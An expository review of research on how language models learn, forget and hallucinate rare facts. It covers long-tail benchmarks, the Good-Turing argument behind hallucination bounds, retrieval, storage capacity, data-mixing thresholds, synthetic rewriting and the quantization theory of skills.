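Other recent tests show that smaller models, at least, still don't know much of the long tail of rare facts. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, built 791,060 questions from Arabic Wikipedia, each in Arabic and in English, and put them to five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers per question and labelled a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter were right. Depending on the model and the language, 67 to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the most popular tenth, each model had at least 58% unknown. The automatic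 grading was somewhat too strict, but its estimated error of 5 to 13% is far too small to change the overall result.

The five models also tended to lack the same facts. For pairs of models from different families, 75 to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one model were unknown to both. Much of this overlap is unavoidable when each model fails on most of the list, but it exceeded chance for every pair. This is probably because web corpora cover and neglect the same subjects, as Kandpal and colleagues found when they compared five corpora.

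Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the unknown facts are missing from the models, because in 91 to 98% of cases none of the eight answers was right. That conflicts with Calderon and colleagues' view that models have stored most rare facts but can't recall them. But Aijaz and colleagues never gave the models the original passage, so they can't rule out that the models had stored some facts they would supply only in that context. The two studies also tested different models. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest of Google's open Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, had failed to encode 23%. Both accounts could be right if small models mostly lack rare facts and the largest ones mostly fail to recall them.

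How well a model appears to do also depends on what counts as success. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which the sources give more than one account. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer to 97 to 98% of them. But the best open model with more than a trillion parameters gave all the documented accounts for only 52% of the questions, and open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so for about 5% on average.

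*Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by popularity, using the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database. It then measured recall, the share of the reference information that a model produced. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% for the least popular group to 39% for the most popular. Its precision, the share of its output that was correct, hardly changed (76% and 79%). Its output on less popular entities was therefore mostly less complete rather than less accurate. Popularity made almost no difference to Llama 4 Scout's recall, which was 6 to 8% in every group.

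Scores on popular benchmarks are harder to interpret because test makers often select for questions that models fail on. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, includes 2,104 questions that can be answered from Wikipedia but were difficult for a group of open models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* reports 22% accuracy for the small model gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for the older o4-mini. Low scores on tests like these show that some questions are still hard for models, but they don't measure how well models know rare facts in general.

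### What changed after 2022

Models now train on much more text for their size. BLOOM's developers trained the largest version on about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on about 14 trillion, more than 500 per parameter. A larger corpus contains more mentions of many rare facts, and the model also does more computation on them. Google trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more text than the smaller ones, so size alone may not account for the fall in encoding failures from 85% to 23% within that family.

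Some developers also rewrite documents or turn them into questions and answers before training, so that the model processes the same fact in several forms. Calderon and colleagues suggest doing this to improve recall. Companies disclose too little about their data for outsiders to tell how much it has improved their models.

Later training can help as well. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for linking entities that a text corpus also links. The researchers applied it to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions that Mallen and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study the effect of popularity. Accuracy rose by an average of 7 points for the least popular quarter of the questions and 12 for the most popular, which widened the gap between obscure and famous entities.

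Reasoning at answer time, by contrast, narrows the gap between rare and popular facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5 to 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Reasoning therefore seems mainly to help a model retrieve facts it has already stored. That would explain why it did little for Gemma 4 12B in Aijaz and colleagues' test, where the share of facts clearly known rose from 6.5 to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0 to 11.7% in English.

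### Facts seen once and invented answers

A model that lacks a fact often produces a plausible falsehood, known as a hallucination, instead of saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that under certain conditions pretraining makes hallucination unavoidable, and that the share of facts appearing exactly once in the corpus sets a minimum hallucination rate.

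The argument starts from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a corpus consists of n statements drawn at random, and fact i has probability pᵢ in each draw. The chance that the next statement gives a fact that isn't yet in the corpus is, on average,

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Fact i appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all facts and dividing by n gives the expected share of the corpus made up of facts that appear once:

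Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums are almost identical, so counting the share of one-off facts gives an estimate of the chance of meeting a new fact, which nobody can observe directly. Removing one statement from the corpus also shows why this works, because the rest will lack its fact only if that fact appeared once. In the 50,000-item corpus from earlier, one-off items make up about 17% of the draws, so a new draw has about a 17% chance of being an item the corpus lacks.

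Now suppose a corpus has ten statements about birthdays. Four give Ada's, three give Ben's, and Carla, Dev and Emil have one each. Three of the ten statements are one-offs, so about 30% of further birthday statements should concern people who aren't in the corpus. A model that reproduces the pattern of real text would therefore produce statements about new people about 30% of the time. It has no information about their birthdays, so it will pick the wrong date in 364 cases out of 365. Nearly 30% of its birthday statements will be false. (Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks as the corpus grows.)

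Kalai and Vempala's result has this form:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small correction terms

A model is calibrated if, among all the statements to which it gives the same probability, that probability equals their average frequency in real text. A model that only repeated the ten statements would never invent a birthday. But it would give no probability to statements about new people, which make up 30% of real statements, so its miscalibration would be at least 30% and the minimum would fall to zero.

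Under the theorem, a model could still learn the one-off facts themselves perfectly, including Carla's, Dev's and Emil's birthdays. The number of one-off facts only indicates how many people are missing from the corpus, and the model would invent birthdays for those people.

The proof simplifies by assuming that the corpus contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the documents are independent draws from a world that doesn't change. It also assumes that there are far more possible falsehoods than truths. Most importantly, it assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the corpus makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. This last assumption fits birthdays much better than arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule.

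The theorem also doesn't explain most of the errors in Kandpal and colleagues' experiments. The largest BLOOM model missed three quarters of the questions with around 10 relevant documents, but Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong that appear more than once in its training data. These errors must have other causes, such as limited storage or too little training on each fact.

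### Prompts, abstentions and replies

The 2023 theorem covers text that a model produces without being asked anything. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". They turned the model into a classifier that sees an equal mixture of true answers and random false ones, and labels an answer valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that the model's error rate when it produces answers is at least about twice the classifier's. For a birthday missing from the corpus, nothing distinguishes the true date from the others, so the classifier is wrong about half the time and the model is therefore wrong on nearly every such question.

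If 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear once, the error rate under the new theorem is at least 20% minus miscalibration and two corrections. With 364 wrong dates per person, the first correction is about half a percentage point. The second is about 12 points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also showed that some calibrated learner can get close to this minimum, so the theorem can't be made much stronger without further assumptions.

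Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can change this. Hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished product, since a model could refuse to answer anything it isn't sure of. They argue that it persists partly because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% sure.

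On SimpleQA, OpenAI's small model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, also a small model, declined 52% and got 26% wrong. They answered almost the same share correctly, 24% and 22%, so the newer model's lower error rate came from declining more often.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that the argument doesn't depend on calibration. If only a tiny fraction of unseen statements are true and the model can't tell which, almost everything it produces beyond its training data will be false. How often it hallucinates therefore depends largely on how often it produces new statements. They also showed that a larger corpus can't fix this by itself as long as the model keeps producing new statements. Like the original theorem, this applies only to arbitrary facts, not to new statements the model can work out, such as the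 sum of two numbers it has never seen together.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies, repeating some of the examples to make the models overconfident. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40% in one model, T5-small, and left its accuracy roughly unchanged.

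This supports the predicted trade-off between calibration and invention, but the remedy may not work in current models. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's large language models, repetition late in training increased hallucination. Early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10%.

### Looking facts up

With retrieval, a system can search for documents, so it doesn't need to have memorized every fact. Kandpal and colleagues first tested an ideal version of this by giving GPT-Neo models the section of Wikipedia that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts, and became highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, as it had been for people.

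They then used an ordinary search program, which picked three Wikipedia paragraphs by matching words. The models improved at every level of frequency and no longer did especially badly on rare facts. Accuracy still depended somewhat on frequency, because the search program was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for rare facts.

With retrieval, current models come close to solving short factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a corrected version of SimpleQA, reports nearly perfect scores for models that can use tools, and recommends the test only for measuring what models know without tools. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also lists retrieval among the effective remedies. Retrieval can help only if someone has written the fact down where the system can find it.

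Models can do somewhat worse on rare subjects even when the prompt contains the facts. In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) gave open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters short lists of facts and asked them to express the facts in English, Italian or Spanish sentences. When the facts concerned obscure entities, the sentences tended to be less similar in meaning to human-written ones, and the models were almost always less certain of their wording.

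The problem is harder when the rare item is the answer rather than the subject of the question. Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt described the patient's relevant symptoms. A system can easily look up a named disease, but here it would have to identify the disease from symptoms that many common diseases may share.

A system also has to decide when to search, and models often fail to admit that they don't know something. In Aijaz and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B expressed doubt on 51.5% of the Arabic questions it couldn't answer but on only 5% of the English ones. Its internal activity was a better guide to what it knew. Given one fact the model knew and one it didn't, a simple classifier that read this activity before the model began its answer could tell which was which about 95% of the time. For two larger models,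 the figure was 89 to 92%. Aijaz and colleagues tested the classifier only on clear-cut cases, so it would probably do worse on facts that a model gets right some of the time.

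## Why are some rare facts learned and others not at all?

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why models like BLOOM miss so many rare facts: a model has limited storage, it partly forgets a fact between appearances, and other text competes for the same parameters. They have tested these ideas mostly with invented facts, which let them control each fact's exposure count, the number of times it appears in training in any wording.

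### How many facts fit in a model?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of information language models store. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. Nothing in one biography helps to predict another, so the information content can be calculated exactly. It is about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They trained models similar to GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, only on these biographies. They then used each model's loss on the names and details to calculate how many bits it had stored.

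With 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At that rate, the details of a million people would fit in a model with about 24 million parameters. With 100 exposures, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

A model's design hardly affected how much it stored after 1,000 exposures to each fact. After 100 exposures, the designs used in the Llama and Mistral models stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2's, and Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to one component that is harder to train. A design choice can reduce how many moderately rare facts a model learns, with little effect on common ones.

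Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later measurement of 3.6 bits per parameter, but also a less optimistic calculation that storing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. These figures are hard to reconcile because researchers have no agreed way to count the bits in real knowledge. But if Allen-Zhu and Li are even roughly right, BLOOM's 176 billion parameters were more than enough to store the facts it missed.

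Models stored useful facts much less efficiently when most of the training text was junk. For the junk, Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies of another 100 million people, which supplied seven eighths of the training tokens. In a run with 200,000 people in the useful data, each person in the junk appeared 0.2 times on average. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, models trained with junk had stored about one twentieth as much of them as models trained without it. Raising the exposures to 300 reduced the shortfall from a factor of 20 to a factor of 3, and 1,000 exposures reduced it to 1.3.

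Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. The damage came from a huge number of facts that were each too rare to learn. If real corpora behave in the same way, the rarest facts make it harder for a model to learn somewhat more common ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the junk reduced what the model learned at 100 exposures by a factor of 2 instead of 20. They suggest that a web page's domain name could serve as such a label.

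### Forgetting between appearances

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracked single facts through training. The researchers took partly trained versions of the open model OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued pretraining them on OLMo's normal corpus. They inserted passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. After every step, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct endings of sentences about each passage.

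Each time a fact appeared in training, the probability the model gave it rose within a few steps, then gradually declined. A model can recall a fact only if these gains build up faster than they fade. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each appearance than the smaller one did, but a model that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues infer that longer pretraining teaches a model more facts because more of them appear often enough to be learned, not because the model learns more from each appearance.

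The decline follows a simple rule. If R is the share of the gain that remains, then between t₁ and t₂ steps after the last appearance,

R(t₂) = R(t₁) − a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

In the larger model, each tenfold increase in the time since the last appearance removed 14% to 26% of the original gain. Extrapolating this trend suggests that the gain would disappear after about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. For the smaller model, most estimates were between 13 billion and 135 billion tokens.

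Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval at which a fact can recur and still be learned. If a fact recurs at longer intervals, the model forgets what it gained from each appearance before the next one, and training for longer at the same rate will never teach it the fact. Their estimates for the larger model imply that a fact would need somewhere between 13 and 210 evenly spaced appearances in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

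These numbers are rough because the researchers followed the forgetting for only 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, and extrapolated by a factor of at least ten to estimate the point of complete loss. The threshold also depends on how developers train the model. When the researchers cut the text processed in each step to a sixteenth, the estimated threshold became dozens of times shorter.

Chang and colleagues also measured only probabilities and didn't check whether the model could produce the facts in an answer. A fact can recur often enough to have a lasting effect on the model and still never become its most likely answer. BLOOM's results suggest that this happens. A fact in ten of its training documents came up about once every 37 billion tokens, which is within the limit estimated for a much smaller model. BLOOM still usually got such facts wrong.

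### Competition with ordinary web text

Facts also compete with everything else that lowers a model's loss, such as grammar and common phrases. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by mixing artificial biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and varied the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that comes from the biographies. They counted a fact as memorized if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words.

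Accuracy jumped instead of rising steadily. The researchers trained a model with 410 million parameters on a mixture containing 1.28 million biographies. Its accuracy was close to zero when biographies made up 10, 20 or 30% of the mixture, and about 80% when they made up 40%. When the researchers kept that share fixed and made the model larger, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then quickly rose above 60%. They call these jumps phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing.

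Below the threshold, longer training made almost no difference. At a mixing ratio of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long as usual, until each of 320,000 biographies had appeared about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still near zero, although 1,000 exposures had been plenty when Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies alone. The model had enough capacity for the biographies, since it could store 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, and they contained only about 15 million if they were as detailed as Allen-Zhu and Li's. It evidently used that capacity for the web text.

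Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, which means filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so an ideally trained model would use its capacity wherever it lowers that average most. Storing a fact lowers the loss every time the fact comes up, so its value depends on its frequency. If all the biographies are equally common, they are equally valuable. Capacity used for web text, by contrast, has diminishing returns, because the most common patterns lower the loss most and later ones lower it less.

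Suppose a model's capacity comes in equal blocks. The first block used for web text lowers the loss by 100 units, and the next five lower it by 41, 24, 16, 12 and 10. The biographies would fill two blocks, each of which lowers the loss by 11. A model with five blocks uses them all for web text, because even the fifth lowers the loss by 12. A model with seven blocks uses the other two for the biographies, because a sixth block of web text would lower the loss by only 10.

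If the biographies are half as common, each block used for them saves 5.5 (ignoring the slight increase in the share of web text). The model now has to use nine blocks for web text before the biographies become worthwhile.

| Total capacity | Blocks used for biographies that save 11 each | Blocks used for biographies that save 5.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 blocks | 0 | 0 |
| 6 blocks | 1 | 0 |
| 7 blocks | 2 | 0 |
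| 9 blocks | 2 | 0 |
| 10 blocks | 2 | 1 |
| 11 blocks | 2 | 2 |

The five-block model learns none of the biographies, even though they would fill less than half of its capacity, while the seven-block model learns all of them. The larger model has capacity left after learning the web-text patterns that reduce loss the most, and learning the biographies is the best use of that remaining capacity. Longer training doesn't change what either model learns, because the reduction in loss depends on each source's share of the text, not on how many times it has appeared.

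The same reasoning gives a formula for the rarest fact that a model of a given size will learn. The loss on web text typically falls with capacity M as C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants. A little extra capacity therefore saves an amount proportional to 1/M^(α+1). A fact is worth storing only if its frequency is high enough to save more than that, so

minimum frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. To test this, they trained models on a mixture in which 1% of the text came from 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency. They measured an exponent of 1.152. With that exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

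Both the knapsack argument and the learnability threshold depend on a fact's frequency relative to other text. On their own, they imply that adding enough unrelated text to a corpus would stop a model from learning a fact, however many documents stated it. But experiments with deliberately planted documents have found that a roughly fixed number of them, rather than a fixed share of the corpus, is enough to produce certain behaviours.

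### Are thresholds as sharp in real corpora?

The jumps in Gu and colleagues' results are sharp partly because, in most of the experiments, all the biographies were equally common and had the same form, so they became worth learning at the same point. Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, and Gu and colleagues accept that the jumps may be less visible in a varied source such as Wikipedia, though they expect each individual fact to have a threshold. The biographies also made up an unrealistically large share of the training data, mostly 10% or more, whereas Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training corpus.

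The theory also simplifies by assuming that training has made the best possible use of the model's capacity and that the web text contains nothing that helps with the biographies. Real facts are connected, so a model that knows a composer's nationality and period can more easily learn who the composer's teachers were, but it has to memorize a random birth date without help from other facts.

Tests on real facts support the idea that larger models generally learn rarer facts. Gu and colleagues used page views as a stand-in for frequency and found the minimum popularity at which models in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families answered at least 60% of questions correctly. This minimum fell with model size roughly as a power law, but at different rates in different families.

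*Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models trained on the same data, found that more training data per parameter doesn't make up for a model's small size. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, was trained on 791 tokens per parameter, and the largest, with 6 billion, on only 22. Yet accuracy on a test of factual questions rose by about 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

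However, the curves for real facts are smoother. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and others with fewer than 50. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, reference accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, rising gradually with the logarithms of model size and number of publications. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation in accuracy, and 74 to 94% within a single model family.

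Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more concepts than it has separate directions to represent them in, so the concepts interfere with each other. Frequent concepts have stronger signals, and larger models have less interference. In this account, a model recalls a concept when its signal is stronger than the interference, so each concept also has a threshold. The curve is smooth because it averages over many concepts with different signal strengths. A smooth average therefore doesn't rule out sharp thresholds for single facts, and these data can't show whether interference or the knapsack argument is the better explanation.

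There is stronger evidence against a strict minimum number of exposures. *LUMOS* (2026) tested models on entities that appeared only once in their corpus. On multiple-choice questions where random guessing would score 25%, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 54% and one with 32 billion scored 68%. Some of this accuracy may come from clues in the questions or from related knowledge. The models did much worse when they had to state the facts consistently, which suggests that one appearance can be enough for a model to recognize an answer but not to recall it.

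### Why wording matters as well as count

A model that sees the same text many times can learn to recite it without learning the fact it contains. Allen-Zhu and Li compared biographies that they reworded at every exposure with biographies that kept one fixed wording. After 1,000 exposures, models had stored almost as many bits from the fixed biographies as from the reworded ones. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models trained on reworded biographies could answer most of the questions. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that models trained on fixed wording could answer almost none, even though they could complete the original sentences.

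Chang and colleagues observed part of the reason in OLMo. Exact repeats raised the model's probabilities more at first than paraphrases did, but their gains usually faded faster, and by the end of the experiment the gains from both were about equal.

Repeating the same statement of a fact doesn't teach a model to use it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a single statement of a new fact. The model learned to recite the statement but not to apply it or combine it with other facts, even when they trained it for eight times as long. When they used the same amount of training on 24 different prompts about the fact, the shortfall in accuracy shrank to 5.4 percentage points.

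Too much repetition can make a model forget facts it had learned. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 passes over the same documents. Its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while its loss on the documents kept falling. Recall improved least for entities that had been rare in the original pretraining, and the model never learned some of them.

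### Rewriting rare facts so that models learn them

If a fact appears too rarely or in only one wording, developers can have a language model write more text about it. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) did this with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Its method, EntiGraph, lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then asks a language model to explain how the document relates each pair or group of three. GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times the length of the originals.

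After training on this text, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on four-choice questions about the documents, answered without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone slightly lowered its accuracy. Ordinary paraphrasing helped much less than EntiGraph, and its benefit levelled off early. With EntiGraph text, accuracy kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, up to the full 455 million tokens. The original model reached 60.4% when it could search the documents.

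Yang and colleagues argue that EntiGraph rearranges the facts in its source documents rather than adding new ones. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model trained on both may never learn how A relates to C, but the generated text can state the connection directly. In their mathematical model, accuracy therefore levels off once the generated text has stated everything that follows from the original documents.

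Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, got larger gains by having the model generate its own study strategies for each document, such as building a timeline, drawing analogies or quizzing itself, and then write new text using each one. The researchers tested this on 3,449 difficult SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. They trained Llama 3.1 8B either on the relevant articles or on about 4 billion words generated from them.

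| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7% |
| The articles, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

The original model also scored 66% when it was given the right article. The version of Active Reading in the table used information about the kind of test to expect, but a version without that information still reached 63%. The gain doesn't seem to come from a stronger model's knowledge, since the 8-billion-parameter model learned slightly better from text it wrote itself than from text written by a 70-billion-parameter model.

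Variety is the most likely explanation. In a sample of 100 questions, nearly all the answers appeared somewhere in the text from every method, and most often in the generated questions and answers, but the text from Active Reading had much less repeated wording. The method has since spread to specialist models. *EVE* (2026), for example, used it to generate training text about Earth observation.

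A fact's frequency can also be raised by shortening the text around it or by leaving other facts out. Gu and colleagues tried both. In one experiment, Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people made up 10% of the training text, and the researchers added short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation. When these entries totaled 30% of the length of the original biographies, a 410-million-parameter model learned about 20 times as many facts. In another experiment, a model of the same size learned almost nothing from 1.28 million artificial biographies. When the researchers randomly discarded 44% of them, the model learned about 40% of the facts in the full set. When they discarded only 37.5%, accuracy was nearly zero, as the knapsack argument predicts for facts just below the threshold.

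Rewriting is harder to make work as the number of facts grows. Lin and colleagues reached 66% accuracy when training on only about 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles, and accuracy fell substantially when they added 4 or 16 times as many. They recovered it by making larger adjustments to the parameters at each step and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text. This worked even when the target articles' share of the training text fell from 80% to 2.5%, with the same number of training steps on them. An 8-billion-parameter model may be large enough that even a 2.5% share is above the threshold. Lin and colleagues don't know why the ordinary text helped.

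They then generated a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles, or about 170,000 tokens per article. They trained a model called WikiExpert on these and an equal amount of ordinary text, for 8 trillion tokens in total. It scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3% for the original Llama model and higher than the 17.1% of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. On Natural Questions, which asks about more common facts, it improved only from 29.0% to 31.2%, while the larger model scored 41.5%. WikiExpert still missed more than three quarters of the SimpleQA questions, though some of those have no source in Wikipedia.

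## Do skills depend on rare examples as facts do?

A model can learn a minor poet's birthplace only from text that states or implies it. A skill such as multiplying numbers or fixing a program may be different, because a model can learn it from text on many subjects. Some researchers treat abilities as a long list of separate skills, most of them rarely useful, which a model learns much as it learns facts. Others think general skills come from procedures that recur in a huge number of documents, and so don't depend on any small part of the corpus.

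### Skills as a long-tailed list

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A unit might be one fact, one grammatical rule or one algorithm. In their theory, a model either has a unit or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used units first. The frequencies follow a power law similar to Zipf's:

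pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here pₖ is the probability that a given prediction uses skill k, and α is a positive constant. Dividing by ζ(α+1), which is the sum 1 + 1/2^(α+1) + 1/3^(α+1) + …, makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose each prediction uses one skill, and its loss is b if the model lacks the skill and a if it has it. A model with the n most common skills then has an average loss of

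Lₙ = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum of k^−(α+1) over all the skills past rank n is close to the area under the curve, n^−α/α. Substituting this gives

Lₙ − a ≈ (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

So the removable loss, the part above the minimum a, falls in proportion to n^−α. The average loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill all at once, because each skill affects only a small share of the predictions.

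With α = 0.5, the divisor is about 2.61. The last column below assumes that a model needs 100 relevant examples to learn a skill.

| Skills learned | Frequency of the rarest one | Removable loss that remains | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 62% | 261 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 24% | 8,300 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,600 | 7.6% | 261,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 2.4% | 8.3 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.6 million | 0.8% | 261 million |

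To halve its remaining loss, a model must learn four times as many skills, and the rarest of these is eight times as rare as the rarest it had learned before. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the model must be four times as large. It also needs eight times as much data to provide enough examples of the rarest skill.

The tail matters much more if α is small. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the effect of model size in a family of language models. With α = 0.083, about 44% of the removable loss would remain after 10,000 skills, and halving that remainder would take about 4,200 times as many skills. Most of the possible improvement would come from a very large number of skills that each reduce the loss only slightly.

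In this theory, skills have the same kind of threshold as facts. The rarest skill that a model with N parameters can learn has a frequency proportional to 1/N^(α+1), the same formula Gu and colleagues derived for rare facts. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to developers who have run out of new text. Training on the same corpus again doesn't add rare skills to it, so a larger model gains less unless it also gets new data.

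### How separate are the skills?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input was 100 random bits (zeros and ones) and a marker for one of the subtasks. The network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits, different for each subtask, was odd or even. It learned each subtask abruptly, and roughly in order of frequency, while its average loss fell smoothly. Rare subtasks took less time to learn than the theory predicts. Halving a subtask's frequency multiplied the training time by about 1.75 instead of 2.

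The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as expected if predicting them depended on a single skill. For most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. Either most predictions depend on several skills, or learning is more gradual than the theory assumes.

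They also tried to identify individual skills by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouping those that would adjust its parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group sizes should fall with an exponent of about 1.08, and the measured value was 1.24. But the uncertainty was at least 0.2, and on the artificial problem, where the true exponent was 1.4, the method gave about 1.1. The result is compatible with the theory but only weakly supports it.

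Later researchers have kept the idea of a long tail of skills but questioned the details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models slowly built useful internal features before they suddenly mastered a task, so a sudden jump in accuracy doesn't prove that the learning was sudden.

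For rare skills, the theory's most important assumption is probably that skills are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the theory for largely ignoring how skills build on each other, a weakness Michaud and colleagues had acknowledged. If a rare skill combines several common ones, a model gets far more relevant practice than it would from examples of the combination alone. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A model might then need few examples of the rare skill itself.

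### Tracing an answer to training documents

If general skills come from shared procedures, the same documents should help a model with many different problems. Researchers can test this with influence functions, the method that Zheng and Jiang used on a small model. For language models, it works as follows:

1. Choose a prompt and an answer, and calculate which small changes to the parameters would make the answer more likely.
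2. Calculate how training on a particular passage would push the parameters.
3. Correct this push for the rest of the corpus, because training resists changes that would make other predictions worse.
4. Multiply the results of steps 1 and 3, parameter by parameter, and add up the products.

In symbols,

influence = ∇log P(answer) · H⁻¹ ∇log P(passage)

Here ∇ stands for a list of how fast the log-probability changes with each parameter. H is a table of how sharply the training loss curves for every pair of parameters. The correction in step 3 in effect divides by H. An influence of 1 means that adding one copy of the passage to the corpus would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7.

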